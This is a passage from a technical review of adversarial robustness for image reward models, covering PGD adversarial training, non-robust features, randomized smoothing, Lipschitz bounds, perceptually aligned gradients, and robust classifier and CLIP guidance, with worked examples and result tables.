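$$\delta_w \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_w-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x r(x_w+\delta_w,c)\big),\qquad \delta_l \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_l+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x r(x_l+\delta_l,c)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon$ limits every entry to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel in the rejected picture is 120 and the random start adds 3. If the gradient stays positive, the change grows to 5 and then 7. The third step would take it to 9, so the projection reduces it to 8, and the pixel ends at 128.

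It matters that the attack used in training takes several steps. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on a single gradient-sign step with a large radius, the networks adapted to that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to PGD. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures to check whether it misses much worse changes. The resulting changes differed but produced nearly the same losses. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD. Reward-gradient fine-tuning also relies only on gradients, so a reward model that withstands PGD should also withstand the generator, as long as the generator's pictures stay within the radius of pictures in the comparison data.

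The weight update treats the altered pair as ordinary data, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring this dependence when the function is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily in the experiments.

### A worked example

A linear reward model shows which parts of a score this training removes. Let the score be the sum of a picture's features, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$, and let $d_i$ be the average amount by which feature $i$ is higher in preferred pictures than in rejected ones. An attacker who can move every feature by $\varepsilon$ takes $\varepsilon|w_i|$ from the preferred picture's score and adds the same amount to the rejected picture's score. The average lead, or margin, in the worst case is therefore

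$$\sum_i w_i d_i \;-\; 2\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose one feature measures real quality, and 10,000 others are faint pixel patterns that are each slightly more common in preferred pictures. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$:

| | Weight | Average difference | Ordinary margin | Worst-case margin | Gain from raising each feature by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality feature | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
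| 10,000 weak features together | 0.01 each | 0.015 each | 1.5 | −0.50 | 1.0 |
| Whole model | | | 2.0 | −0.01 | 1.005 |

Ordinary training keeps the weak features because they lower the loss on an average pair from 0.47 to 0.13. Under attack, the whole model has a loss of 0.70, compared with 0.48 for the quality feature alone, so adversarial training drops the weak features.

The last column shows how a generator would raise each model's score. A gradient-sign step of 0.01 raises the whole model's score by about 1, and 99.5% of that gain comes from the weak features. With a step along the raw gradient, which moves each feature in proportion to its weight, 80% of the gain still comes from them. Once the weak features are gone, the generator can raise the score only by raising quality. Gaining 1 point then takes 200 steps of 0.01, which raise the quality feature by 2, twice the usual difference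 between a preferred and a rejected picture.

Each feature contributes $|w_i|(d_i - 2\varepsilon)$ to the worst-case margin if its weight has the right sign. Adversarial training therefore drops features whose average difference is below $2\varepsilon$, at least when they vary independently of the others. At a radius of $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the weak features would still add 0.5 to the worst-case margin, so the model would keep them. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, even the quality feature would be useless, and the best model would give every picture the same score.

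Training with random pixel noise would not remove the weak features, because moving every feature by 0.01 at random typically shifts the margin by only 0.016, while an attack shifts it by 2.01.

Whether a feature passes the threshold depends on the size of its average difference, not on whether people care about it. If preferred pictures were more saturated than rejected ones by 0.3 on average, saturation would pass easily, and a robust reward model would keep rewarding more of it after people stopped preferring it. Colour jitter, which *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* combined with pixel noise, is better suited to this problem. Randomly changing the saturation of the training pictures makes saturation a less reliable clue to which picture people preferred.

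### Robust and non-robust features

The split between one reliable feature and many fragile ones comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their artificial data, each example has a label of +1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, say, and many others lean only slightly towards it. With 10,000 weak features that each lean by 0.04, against a random spread of 1, their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who moves each of them by 0.08 reverses every lean, and accuracy falls below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the reliable feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. (Robustness costs accuracy here because the weak features carried real information.)

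Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear classifier that told handwritten fives from sevens. With ordinary training, the classifier gave weight to pixels that barely correlated with the answer, while with adversarial training it ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Some weak correlations arise by chance. In 100,000 comparisons, the average of an irrelevant feature with a standard deviation of 1 will typically differ by about 0.003 between preferred and rejected pictures, and ordinary training will use that difference.

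Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the distinction into definitions. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label $y$, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

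A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether real photographs contain features that people can't see but that help a network classify them. Each CIFAR-10 training picture was altered imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and that class became its new label. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. A fresh network trained on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, all pictures from the same original class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would give wrong answers on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The imperceptible changes must therefore have carried information that helps to classify real photographs.

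Comparison data that covers many generators could contain similar information. If the better generators leave a faint trace in their pictures, the trace will predict people's choices even though nobody sees it. A reward model that learns the trace will be more accurate on such data, and a generator trained on that model's gradient can add the trace without improving the picture. A held-out reward model trained on similar comparisons might not expose this, because it could reward the same trace. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples carry over between networks because separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features.

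Some adversarial examples instead exploit a quirk of a single network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) replicated the relabelling experiments, then looked for such examples by testing each successful attack on four copies of the target, trained from different random starting weights. At a radius of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network barely affected the copies. At 8/255, almost all of them affected the copies too, because the attacks had switched to features that all the networks shared. A held-out reward model should therefore be good at catching exploits of one model's quirks but poor at catching exploits of shared features.

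Adversarial training helped against both quirks and shared features. To exploit a shared feature, an attacker had to change pixel values by an average of 0.013 for an ordinary network and 0.051 for an adversarially trained one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Crawford and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights instead of its inputs. It reduced the quirks, but the average change needed to exploit a shared feature stayed at 0.013.

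### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the score at a picture with the average score of many noisy copies:

$$\tilde r(x,c)=\mathbb{E}_{n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[r(x+n,c)\big]$$

The averaging evens out narrow spikes in the score, and a larger noise level $\sigma$ evens out wider ones but also blurs real differences between pictures. If the original score always stays within a range of width $B$, the smoothed score obeys

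$$|\tilde r(x+\delta,c)-\tilde r(x,c)|\le \frac{0.4\,B\,\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

This bound holds for every picture and every change, so there is no need to search for the worst change. But once the change is longer than $2.5\sigma$, the bound exceeds $B$ and is too loose to be useful. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 0.01 produces a change of length 3.9. A useful bound at that length needs $\sigma$ above 1.5, which is more than the whole range of pixel values, so the noise would hide the picture.

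Smoothing also leaves the linear model in the worked example unchanged, because the noise averages to zero. The smoothed score equals the original, and the 10,000 weak features keep their weights. Smoothing can remove erratic behaviour around a picture, but without retraining it cannot remove a steady reliance on faint patterns. This may be why Ganz and Elad found that smoothing improved CLIP's input gradients somewhat, but less than adversarial training did. Smoothing is also slow, because it estimates the average score from many noisy copies of each picture. The estimate has some error, so in practice the guarantee holds only with high probability.

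### Limits on how fast the score can change

A score is $L$-Lipschitz if changing the picture by some distance never changes the score by more than $L$ times that distance:

$$|r(x+\delta,c)-r(x,c)|\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Suppose a reward model's score changes by at most $L$ points per unit of change in a picture. If the preferred picture leads by $m$ points, it provably stays ahead as long as each picture changes by less than $m/2L$. Adversarial training gives evidence only against the attacks that someone has tried.

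Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a similarity metric with such a limit. They trained its network to imitate DreamSim, an existing metric, and then adjusted it on human comparisons. Each layer is designed so that it cannot move two inputs further apart, so the whole network cannot either. When one of two pictures changes, the distance the metric reports between them therefore changes by at most the length of that change. This guarantee has the same weakness as smoothing when the change is large. The metric's distances run from 0 to 2, so the guarantee rules nothing out for a change of 0.01 in every pixel value, where the limit is 3.9.

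A Lipschitz limit improves the direction of the input gradient only if the model must also keep clear margins, because it then has to get them from features that separate the pictures efficiently. Without that requirement, the model could simply halve every score, which halves $L$ but leaves the gradient's direction unchanged, so the generator would move toward the same pictures. The choice of norm also matters a great deal. In the worked example, the largest average margin under an $L_2$ limit comes from weights proportional to the average differences. The weak features would still supply 69% of that margin, compared with 75% before, whereas the $L_\infty$ radius removed them entirely. Ilyas and colleagues likewise prove, for a simple statistical model, that adversarial training with an $L_2$ radius makes a classifier less sensitive to non-robust features without excluding them.

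A gradient penalty is simpler to add to an existing reward model. For a small $L_\infty$ change of size $\varepsilon$, the score can rise by at most about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x r\|_1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) adds a penalty on this norm to the training loss, which reduced how much attacks changed the scores of four image-quality models. For a linear model, the norm is $\sum_i|w_i|$, the same quantity that adversarial training subtracts from the margin. For a deep network, the penalty controls the gradient only at the training images, so it doesn't guarantee a small gradient even a short distance away.

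### Outside the radius

None of these methods guarantees correct scores for images far from the training data. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues stayed accurate against attacks up to its training radius of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger radii. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 61.6% of attacked images correctly at a radius of 8/255, 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255.

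Fine-tuning can easily change a generator's pictures by more than a radius of 8/255. Turning a mid-grey background white, for example, changes each of its pixel values by 127/255, about 16 times that radius. Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz limits also apply to pictures outside the radius, but they limit only how fast the score changes. A score can satisfy both and still rise slowly and steadily towards pictures people dislike.

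## Why robust models have gradients that people can interpret

Attacks still fool an adversarially trained network once they exceed its training radius. However, a large attack that makes such a network label a dog "cat" often produces a picture that looks like a cat, whereas an attack on an ordinary network produces what looks like the same dog with some noise on it. Robust networks have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning input gradients that show features people associate with the scored class or text. In reward-gradient fine-tuning, the generator is likely to leave the training radius, and what its pictures look like then depends on which changes raise the score there.

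### From gradient maps to whole pictures

Tsipras and colleagues discovered the property by displaying the input gradients of their classifiers as images, only rescaling and clipping the values. They did this for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like static, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice.

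Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD far outside the training radius, training on ImageNet photographs with an $L_2$ radius of 1 and attacking with a radius of 40. When they attacked robust networks, the altered pictures had clear features of another class, and people could often mistake them for members of that class. Blending such a picture with the original gave a smooth, plausible transition between the two classes. Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore small pixel changes that people also ignore, which leaves it with features that people can see. They described these experiments as exploratory, and the evidence consists of example pictures.

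Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, 2019) used the property to generate images. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an $L_2$ radius of 3. To generate an image of a class, they sampled a blurry starting image with roughly the colours and layout of that class, then took 60 gradient steps to raise the class's probability, staying within an $L_2$ distance of 40 from the starting image. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that distance allows an average change of about 0.10 per pixel value, compared with 0.008 in training. The generated images were varied and recognizable, although the classifier was right only 45% of the time on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The same classifier could also fill in missing parts of photographs and turn sketches of animals into photograph-like images.

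The numerical results were mixed. The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier recognizes the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. But their FID, which measures statistical distance from real pictures, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which carry over to other networks, so the classifier behind the Inception Score probably rated them higher than their realism justified. A held-out reward model could similarly overrate responses optimized against a robust reward model.

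Santurkar and colleagues also trained a robust classifier, with an $L_\infty$ radius, to tell horses from zebras. It appeared to associate horses with blue sky, so its gradient did not turn zebras into convincing horses. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task, which a network can partly solve from the background. Blue sky is a large, visible feature, so a small perturbation cannot remove it.

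### Aligned gradients without adversarial training

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested whether randomized smoothing has the same effect. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with random noise added, and smoothed it with noise of standard deviation 0.5. At each of 300 steps towards a chosen class, they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the picture. The results resembled the chosen class but often lacked overall coherence. One picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. More noise tended to produce one whole object, while less noise scattered the object's features across the picture.

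Smoothing has no effect on a linear model, so the improvement must come from reducing erratic variation in a deep network's scores, from the noise in training, or from both. Adversarially training the underlying network as well made little visible difference. Kaur and colleagues judged these results by eye.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients, without showing them any attacked pictures, and then measured their robustness. Their loss adds a term to the usual classification loss:

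$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{k}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_k(x),\, g_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_k$ is the network's raw score for class $k$, and $g_k$ is a target gradient that shows how the picture should change to look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. The crudest target pointed from the picture towards one arbitrary photograph of the class. The best came from diffusion models and rests on Bayes' rule:

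$$\nabla_x \log p(k \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid k) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Each term on the right is a density gradient, the direction in which a picture becomes more probable, either as a member of class $k$ or as a picture in general. A diffusion model can estimate both gradients because it predicts the noise in a picture, and flipping the sign of that prediction and rescaling it gives a density gradient.

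Ganz and colleagues tested their classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. They used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. STL is a collection with only 5,000 training pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network classified correctly:

| Data and network | Training | No attack | $L_2$ attack | $L_\infty$ attack |
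|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Aligned gradients | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| | Adversarial, $L_2$ | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| | Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | Ordinary | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| | Aligned gradients | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| | Adversarial, $L_2$ | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |
| | Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 62.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 |
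| STL, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 82.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Aligned gradients | 74.8 | 66.0 | 43.5 |
| | Adversarial, $L_2$ | 55.0 | 46.0 | 23.3 |
| | Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 54.9 | 46.3 | 28.3 |

Aligning the gradients gave about as much robustness as adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, though it lowered ordinary accuracy by 15 points. It did much better than adversarial training on STL and, against most attacks, with the transformer. Adversarial training is known to work poorly with little data and with transformers trained from scratch, so those comparisons favour the new method. A larger $\lambda$ made the gradients more recognizable and the model more robust. Adding the gradient term to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.9 to 5.3 points.

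The aligned ResNet-18 was also more accurate under some attacks outside the usual radius. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the $L_2$ radius to 1, it classified 30.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 18.8% and 25.3% for the two adversarially trained networks. But under an $L_\infty$ attack of twice the usual size, it classified only 1.9% correctly, compared with 8.0% for the network trained on $L_\infty$ attacks.

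In principle, the same method could train a reward model. The target would be the density gradient of preferred pictures minus that of all pictures for the same prompt. Estimating these gradients would first require training diffusion models on the comparison data, and any errors in those models would pass into the reward.

### What ordinary training leaves open

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a simple argument that a classifier's input gradients can look like anything at all. A classifier computes a raw score $f_k(x)$ for each class and turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

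$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding any single function $g(x)$ of the picture to every raw score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the gradient of every raw score changes by $\nabla g(x)$.

This argument does not carry over to a reward model trained on pairs. A reward model has only one score, and adding $g$ to it changes the loss on a pair to

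$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c) + g(x_w) - g(x_l)\big).$$

Suppose the preferred picture leads by 2 points and $g$ is half a point higher for the rejected one. Adding $g$ shrinks the lead to 1.5 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.20, so training would push against $g$. The loss stays the same on every pair only if $g$ has the same value for both pictures in each pair. A function of the prompt alone satisfies this, but it has no gradient with respect to the pixels, so it cannot affect the generator.

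A reward model's gradient still has two kinds of freedom. One comes from a second construction by Srinivas and Fleuret, which does not need softmax. They add a small, rapid ripple, $g(x) = \epsilon \sin(mx)$. A ripple of height 0.001 changes the difference in reward between any two responses by at most 0.002, and changes the loss by no more than that. But its slope is proportional to $m\epsilon$, which can be made arbitrarily large by increasing $m$. Such a ripple could send the generator's updates in useless directions, though the generator could gain at most 0.002 points from it. Randomized smoothing removes rapid ripples almost completely.

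The other, more dangerous freedom is that $g$ can be constant over all the pictures in the comparison data and slope steeply elsewhere. If every picture in the data had a black border, for example, the score could climb without limit as the border brightened, without changing the loss. Real pictures have many subtler regularities, such as the way neighbouring pixels vary together. A generator that breaks one of them could keep gaining reward, and smoothing would not prevent this because it does not remove a steady slope.

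Srinivas and Fleuret also showed by experiment that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of gradients. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, in four ways. One version had a penalty on the length of its input gradients. Another used score matching, which trains those gradients to resemble density gradients, and a third used a penalty designed to do the opposite. They then made pictures by following each network's gradient from random starting points, and checked how often a separately trained classifier recognized the intended class:

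| Training | Accuracy on real pictures | Generated pictures recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Gradient-length penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The network with the worst gradients was more accurate than the one with score matching. None of the generated pictures looked realistic, and recognition by another network is weaker evidence than recognition by people. Still, the gradient-length penalty gave a large improvement while lowering accuracy by 1.4 points, so it is an obvious thing to try on a reward model.

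### Gradients along the data manifold

The black border is a simple case of a more general account by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like realistic pictures. Srinivas and colleagues model the realistic pictures as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than a picture has pixel values. Starting from a portrait, some directions run along the surface towards other plausible portraits, with warmer light or a slightly turned head, while all other directions leave the surface.

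An input gradient splits into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. The central theorem links the size of the second part to robustness. For a small random change $u$, the score changes by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$. If $u$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. Keeping only the part of $u$ that leaves the manifold, $u_{\text{off}}$, gives the same formula with only the matching part of the gradient. Dividing one by the other yields, for very small changes,

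$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

A network's gradient therefore lies almost entirely along the manifold if and only if the network hardly reacts to changes that leave the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues estimated that the CIFAR-10 manifold has 128 dimensions, while each image has 3,072 pixel values. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have 96% of its squared length off that manifold.

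The next step concerns an ideal classifier, called Bayes optimal, which knows exactly how probable each picture is within each class. Its gradient is a weighted combination of the classes' density gradients:

$$\nabla_x \log p(k \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid k) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

Every term lies along the manifold, so the whole gradient does too. Anything in the picture unrelated to the class, such as the background when the task is to tell cats from dogs, contributes equally to all the density gradients and cancels out. Only the part that carries information about the class remains, and Srinivas and colleagues call this part the signal. They hypothesize that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it lies in the signal directions.

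Robust training penalizes sensitivity in all directions alike, but it should still bring a real network closer to this ideal because the training pictures lie on the manifold. The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to distinguish the classes, so reducing it there raises the classification loss, while reducing it in other directions does not. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this step. The same reasoning applies to a reward model, because the pairwise loss also depends only on scores at the pictures in the data.

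### Too much robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested the account by training ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with varying amounts of robustness, using a gradient penalty, randomized smoothing and adversarial training. They measured how strongly each network reacted to random changes along and off the estimated manifold. They also compared its input gradients with a diffusion model's density gradients, using the similarity metric LPIPS. All three methods produced the same sequence:

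| Regime | Reaction to changes off the manifold | Reaction to changes along it | Accuracy | Input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Normal | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weak | Normal | Still high | Most like density gradients |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Weak | Falls steeply | Less like density gradients |

On small ImageNet pictures, the gradients of adversarially trained networks also became more similar to density gradients at first as robustness increased, then less similar. More robustness is therefore not always better, and Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a network should be no more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

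A reward model would probably become excessively robust at a smaller perturbation radius than a classifier does. Sharpness, skin texture and the shape of an eye can decide which of two portraits people prefer, and these details may involve only small changes to the pixels, whereas slightly blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its correct label. An excessively robust reward model would be insensitive to such details, so its gradient could not be used to train a generator to get them right. Researchers would have to find the right radius through experiments on preference data, because the values used for classifiers may be too large.

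The hypothesis about signal directions also has a weakness that matters more for reward models than for classifiers. Faint features that predict the label count as signal, even if nobody would notice them in a picture. Better generators may leave traces in comparison data that would also count as signal, so a gradient could lie entirely in the signal directions and still lead a generator to add those traces.

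### Sensible-looking gradients and preferences

A gradient map that looks sensible may be a poor guide to what a network relies on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They ranked the pixels in each picture by gradient size, kept only the highest-ranked ones (say, the top 20%), blanked out the rest and trained a new network on the result. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked pixels. If large gradients mark the pixels that matter, the network trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

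For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful than the highest-ranked ones whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. For adversarially trained networks, the highest-ranked pixels were more useful, and their advantage grew with the perturbation radius. The objection therefore applies mainly to ordinary networks.

Shah and colleagues used an artificial task to find one reason why ordinary networks' gradients are harder to interpret than robust networks' gradients. Each picture had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other contained a fixed pattern irrelevant to the label. Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test pictures correctly, and blanking out the pattern hardly ever changed their answers. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted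 both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They concluded that an ordinary network's gradient also highlights places where useful features appear in other pictures, and they called this effect feature leakage.

Leakage makes the gradient misleading for someone trying to explain a network's decision. It could directly harm a generator, which follows the gradient whether or not the gradient explains anything. A leaky reward model might reward face-like detail wherever faces often appear, even in a picture with no face. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that a robust reward model would do this less.

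Even without leakage, a gradient can point towards a realistic picture that people like less. More saturated colours and bluer skies are both directions along the manifold, and the comparison data determine which the reward model favours. Robust training removes directions that lead to static but does not correct a preference the model has learned wrongly. The classifier experiments could not reveal this problem because they only tested whether a picture looked more like a dog or a solar dish. A reward model's gradient has to show whether a picture that already looks like a dog would be better with softer light.

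Recent work builds on aligned gradients without settling this point. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) looks for realistic changes to a picture that would alter a classifier's decision. It guides the search with adversarially trained ImageNet networks, on the grounds that their gradients follow the data manifold. Kawar and colleagues had similarly used a robust classifier to guide a diffusion model. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) examines whether classifiers match human vision best when they also learn, to some degree, how probable pictures are. It compares them with people on judgements of similarity, responses to uncertain pictures, the cues they use and the features that decide their answers, and allows that a model may resemble people on one of these but not another. A robust reward model could match human vision on all four tests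 and still be wrong about which of two pictures people prefer.

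## Robust classifiers and robust CLIP as guides for image generation

A network's input gradient can also steer a generator while it makes a picture, without changing the generator's weights. Researchers have tried both ordinary and adversarially trained networks as guides, and the comparisons give an idea of how much a robust gradient improves the pictures.

### Classifier guidance

Suppose a diffusion model should make a picture of class $y$, such as "hen". At each sampling step, Bayes' rule splits the direction in which the noisy picture $x_t$ becomes more probable as a hen into two parts:

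$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first part, a density gradient. The second part is the input gradient of a classifier that can recognize hens in noisy pictures. Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, combines the two by correcting the noise prediction at every step:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

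The guidance scale $s$ sets the strength of the correction. At a scale of 1, the correction favours a picture with a 90% probability of being a hen over one with a 60% probability by a factor of 1.5. At a scale of 2, the factor is 2.25. Stronger guidance therefore favours the pictures to which the classifier assigns the highest probability, and reduces variety.

A later technique, classifier-free guidance, needs no classifier because it compares the generator's own predictions with and without the class or prompt. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) describes it as widely used and notes that it also narrows the range of images. Classifier guidance is still useful for testing another network's gradients, because their quality shows directly in the generated images.

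### A robust classifier as the guide

Kawar and colleagues could not use an existing robust classifier, because the guide has to recognize objects at every noise level. They trained a new one on ImageNet photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. They added a random level of noise to each photograph, then ran PGD for up to seven steps within an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, which is an average change of only 0.002 per pixel value. The attack stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer. Without this rule, heavy noise combined with a full attack could have overwhelmed the network early in training.

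They argued for a robust guide partly by citing Srinivas and Fleuret's argument about adding the same function to every raw class score. That argument doesn't apply here, because guidance follows the log-probability, which such a function leaves unchanged. Only the other argument, about small, rapid ripples, applies.

The generator was Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model, which already receives the class label, so the classifier only refined its output. Kawar and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures with each guide at its best guidance scale, and also measured precision and recall at other scales. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones. Recall, which measures variety, is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones.

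| Guide | Scale | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier, best scale | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier, best scale | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary classifier, stronger guidance | 1 | not reported | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Robust classifier, weaker guidance | 0.5 | not reported | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The ordinary classifier lowered FID by 2.94, and replacing it with the robust one lowered it by only another 0.12. Recall, which measures variety, fell from 0.59 to 0.56. The stronger guidance seems to explain that drop, because at a scale of 1 the robust guide had higher precision and recall than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 the choice of guide hardly mattered. The best FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 with no guidance.

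FID may understate the benefit because it relies on Inception, a standard image classifier. Kawar and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that repeatedly following an ordinary classifier's gradient resembles an attack on Inception, which could improve the FID without improving the pictures. So they also showed people a pair of pictures for each of 200 classes, one made with each guide from the same starting noise, and asked which was more realistic and fitted the description better. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust guide, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest expressed no preference. The robust guide therefore received about 55% of the answers that expressed a preference. It had the majority in 61.5% of the pairs, and the ordinary guide in 31.5%.

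This advantage is real but modest. In the few cases where Kawar and colleagues thought the ordinary guide did better, its pictures mostly had better lighting, saturation and focus. A classifier can ignore these qualities, but people often choose between two pictures based on them.

### Robust CLIP and the augmentation shortcut

Many image reward models start from CLIP, so experiments on its gradient are closer to the reward-model case. CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which turn a picture $x$ and a text $c$ into vectors. The score for how well they match is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

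$$s(x,c)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(c)\big)$$

This score has an input gradient, just as a reward does, and before diffusion models became dominant, many programs generated images by following that gradient. One of them, CLIPDraw, adjusts the shapes and colours of curves until the drawing matches a text. Its developers found that this often produced unrecognizable drawings with high scores. They got around this by scoring several randomly altered copies of the drawing, such as different crops, and following the average gradient, a technique called augmentation. This favours visible shapes over patterns that work only at exact pixel positions, because those patterns lose their effect when the copies shift.

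Ganz and Elad replaced the CLIP model in CLIPDraw with CLIPAG, their adversarially trained version, and made 100 drawings in each of four settings. They then measured how often two separate CLIP models, a ViT-H/14 and a ConvNeXt, matched a drawing to its prompt out of all 100, where chance is 1%. They also gave each drawing an aesthetic score from 1 to 10, using a linear layer on top of CLIP that predicts people's ratings of photographs.

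| Guide | Augmentation | Right prompt, ViT-H/14 | Right prompt, ConvNeXt | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 1% | 2% | 3.70 |
| Robust CLIP | No | 32% | 19% | 3.98 |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 70% | 31% | 4.14 |
| Robust CLIP | Yes | 72% | 52% | 4.31 |

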